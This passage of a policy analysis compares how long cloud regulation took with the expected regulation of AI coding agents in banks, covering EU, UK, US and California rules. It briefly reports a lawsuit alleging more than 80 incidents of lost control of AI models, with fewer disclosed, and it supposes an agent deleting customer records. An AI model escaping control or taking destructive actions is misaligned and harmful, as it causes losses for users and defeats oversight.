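Britain moved no faster. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) reports that a Bank of England committee had monitored the risk from cloud suppliers since 2018 and warned in 2021 that financial stability might suffer without more direct oversight. The government announced a plan in 2022, and Parliament passed the statute in 2023. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) records that the detailed rules took effect in January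 2025 but applied to no supplier until the Treasury named one. In July 2026, five years after the warning, the Treasury named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020, about five years after the bank's move to the cloud and one year after its breach became public. The OCC had no cloud-specific rule, so it relied on information security guidelines that covered every bank it supervised, whatever technology they used. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) called the fine the first significant penalty linked to a data breach or to those guidelines.

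### The same lags applied to coding agents

The central forecast for banks has half of their developers using coding agents at least weekly by about October 2026. If binding rules lag agents by as long as they lagged the cloud, they would apply between late 2030 and late 2034, with the first penalties between 2032 and 2036. The forecast has regulated firms reaching the point where agents make half of their code changes between 2028 and 2034, and the point where a quarter of changes go unread between 2029 and 2037. Binding rules would therefore probably arrive after agents had become routine, but they might come before most banks stopped reading the code.

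The comparison is rough because late 2016 is when half of large firms had bought any cloud service, while October 2026 is when half of bank developers were using agents. Nearly every large bank already buys AI, so counting firms would give an earlier start date for agents and put the projected rules a year or more earlier.

A delay also matters more when a technology spreads quickly. In the four years and four months that the Digital Operational Resilience Act took, cloud use among large EU firms would rise from 50% to about 71% at its average pace. Coding agents would go from 50% to about 95% if they spread as fast as Visual Studio Code did. To finish by the time agents reached 71%, lawmakers would have to work more than three times as fast.

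Regulators have some advantages this time. They already have rules for outsourcing, security and AI in general, though whether these apply to coding agents depends on what each one covers. They also don't have to wait until agents are in wide use. American state bank examiners received their first questions about AI in September 2026, when about half of bank developers were using agents.

### European law in December 2026

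The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Writing software is not one of them. If a bank uses a coding agent to maintain an AI system that scores loan applicants, the duties apply to the scoring system, regardless of who or what wrote its code.

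Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament and ministers adopted an amending regulation in June, but the EU did not publish the final text until 24 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

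Other parts of the AI Act already apply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026. These duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have little to do with code. The duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, including the models behind coding agents, began in August 2025. Suppliers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This part of the Act comes closest to covering coding agents, but it applies only to the model's supplier, so a customer is still free to merge code unread.

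The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to code because it covers the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU, however the maker produced them. Under the Act's timetable, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours of discovery. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period.

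The Act leaves large gaps. It does not cover software that a firm writes for its own use, such as a bank's ledger, and it exempts open-source software that nobody develops commercially. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the maker substantially changes them. This exemption will cover much of the code that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026.

### American bank supervisors

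In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' mathematical models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which is usually an early step towards new guidance.

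Agents are still subject to supervision even though the guidance excludes them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion to mean that the general risk management and governance expectations for banks apply to these tools. Stanley (2026) makes the same point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

State officials have gone further. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, though most of the largest have federal charters. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

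By October, three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were also questioning banks about their use of advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). They asked about Chinese-developed technology, the use of agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a disruption. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

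The report relies on six unnamed people, and most of the concerns it describes are about attacks on banks. None of the reported questions is about how a bank reviews code that its own agents write. Supervisors may also have less power to act on the answers now. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

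### California and the White House accord

Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. The other covers far more firms. It prevents a company sued over harm caused by AI that it developed, modified or used from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A startup whose agent deletes a customer's records can still argue that it wasn't negligent, but not that the agent acted on its own.

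California's first big case over agents uses older law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

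According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is right, a subpoena revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. At one violation per incident, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure, but the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more.

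OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, and the state filed suit just under four months later. A ruling could take years. The suit concerns how an AI developer tests its models, so it would do little to settle what a bank or retailer owes when an ordinary coding agent makes a mistake.

AI developers have also made voluntary commitments to the federal government. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have agreed standards to audit against. A company that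 misses a deadline will not be breaking the law.

### Slow and fast instruments

The table sets out how long each kind of instrument takes and whom it reaches. Most of the times come from a single case.

| Instrument | Time it takes | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Over 4 years from proposal to application (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | Financial firms and the suppliers that supervisors name | Firms outside the sector |
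| Supervisory guidance | 13 months from consultation to application (EU cloud guidance) | Banks and investment firms | Their unregulated suppliers |
| Supervisors' questions and letters | Weeks to months | Banks, usually the largest first | Firms with no supervisor |
| Liability suit | Under 4 months to file (California against OpenAI), and often years to decide | Firms whose failures become public | Firms that keep their losses quiet |
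| Voluntary commitments | 3 months from signing to the first deadline (White House accord) | Six AI companies | Their customers |
| Contract and procurement terms | The next signing or renewal | Suppliers with demanding customers | Startups that sell to consumers |
| Supplier's default setting | One software update | Every user who keeps the default | Users of other products, and those who change the setting |

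Changing default settings is the fastest way to control coding agents and reaches the most users, including the startups and hobbyists that no regulator sees. It can also loosen control just as quickly, as happened when Anthropic made auto mode the default. A supervisor who wants quick results might get more from talking to four or five suppliers than from writing a new rule for banks, but would need some power over those suppliers.

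Financial regulators currently have little control over coding agents. The suppliers that EU supervisors have named as critical include Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to PwC Legal. A parliamentary committee had urged the British Treasury to name AI suppliers as well as cloud ones, but the first four it named are all cloud and technology companies (Financial Institutions News, 2026). Some banks get their models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so the new oversight may cover part of that service indirectly. The British regulators' powers cover only whether the service keeps running, not whether an agent writes secure code.

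Large firms outside regulated sectors face far fewer rules and much less scrutiny than regulated firms. A retailer must meet the Cyber Resilience Act for any software it sells in the EU, and listed American companies must control changes to their financial reporting systems. But no specific rule governs how either kind of firm reviews an agent's changes to its warehouse software. This gap is serious because large firms with overloaded reviewers probably account for the most expected harm.

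Startups have even fewer duties, unless they sell to a bank or hospital that writes its own requirements into the contract. Staff outside engineering who build their own tools are the hardest group for regulators to reach, because nobody outside the company knows the tools exist, and often their employer doesn't either. General law on negligence, contracts and personal data still applies to all of these groups, but it mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong.

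### Whether existing rules are enough

Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some of their existing tools to check that banks' AI operates safely. The law gives this argument a good deal of support. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems, and the detailed rules under it require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who requested or made it. Both duties apply whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code. The FCA likewise stresses that British firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. Capital One incurred a penalty even though the OCC's security guidelines were not written for the cloud.

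Rules that don't name a specific technology also last longer. The European Banking Authority kept its cloud guidance general so that it would not go out of date. A detailed rule on coding assistants written in early 2024 would have covered tools that suggested a line at a time and been of little use for agents that submit finished changes.

But these rules assume that one person wrote the change and another has time to read it. Suppose a bank's reviewers have 500 hours a month to approve 1,000 changes, or half an hour for each. If agents raise the number to 5,000, each change gets six minutes. The bank would still have a named approver and a complete record for every change, so an examiner who checked the paperwork would find nothing wrong. In *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, Yadav (2026) writes that people can now rewrite payment code faster than they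 can check its reliability, and that banks need new ways to verify changes.

The requirement of independence is also hard to interpret. A bank could have one agent write a change and a second agent, running the same model, approve it. The two might formally belong to different departments and still miss the same flaws. A supervisor could rule that this breaks the requirement, but until one does, banks will interpret it for themselves.

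Existing rules therefore work better for punishing a bank after unread code causes a failure than for preventing one, because they don't specify how much review is enough. A supervisor can fix part of this without new legislation by asking banks for the median time reviewers spend on each agent-written change, or the share of changes they reject. An approval rate near 100% with a median review time of six minutes would reveal a problem that isn't visible from the signatures alone.

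### A rule that arrives after the practice it governs

Suppose the American agencies' planned request for information leads to guidance on coding agents that requires banks to record which changes agents wrote.

1. The agencies announced the request on 17 April 2026. The European Banking Authority took two years and ten months to get from its survey to guidance that applied. At that pace, the American guidance would apply in February 2029.
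2. In April 2026 about 42% of bank developers were using agents at least weekly. If agents spread at the pace of Visual Studio Code, the share would be about 83% by February 2029. The guidance would come a few months after banks passed the 80% mark.
3. If agents kept up their own recent pace, banks would pass 80% in August 2027, and the guidance would be 18 months late. If they slowed to Git's later pace, it would arrive more than a year early.
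4. Now take a bank that merges 10,000 changes a month, and suppose that agents' share of them rises steadily from 10% to 40% over those 34 months. By the time the guidance applies, the bank will have merged about 85,000 changes written by agents.

The bank could start keeping records in February 2029, but it could not reliably reconstruct the earlier ones. Agents often leave no mark on their commits, and developers who merged them will have changed jobs. If researchers then found that a particular model had introduced a flaw, the bank would have to search all of its code from those years instead of only the 85,000 changes. A bank that had cut its reviewers would also have to hire and train new ones before it could comply.

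The agencies could avoid most of this with little effort by asking banks, in a supervisory letter, to leave their agents' commit marks switched on and to keep the logs, which most of these products can already produce. Banks could do that in early 2027, while the agencies are still deciding what the full guidance should require.
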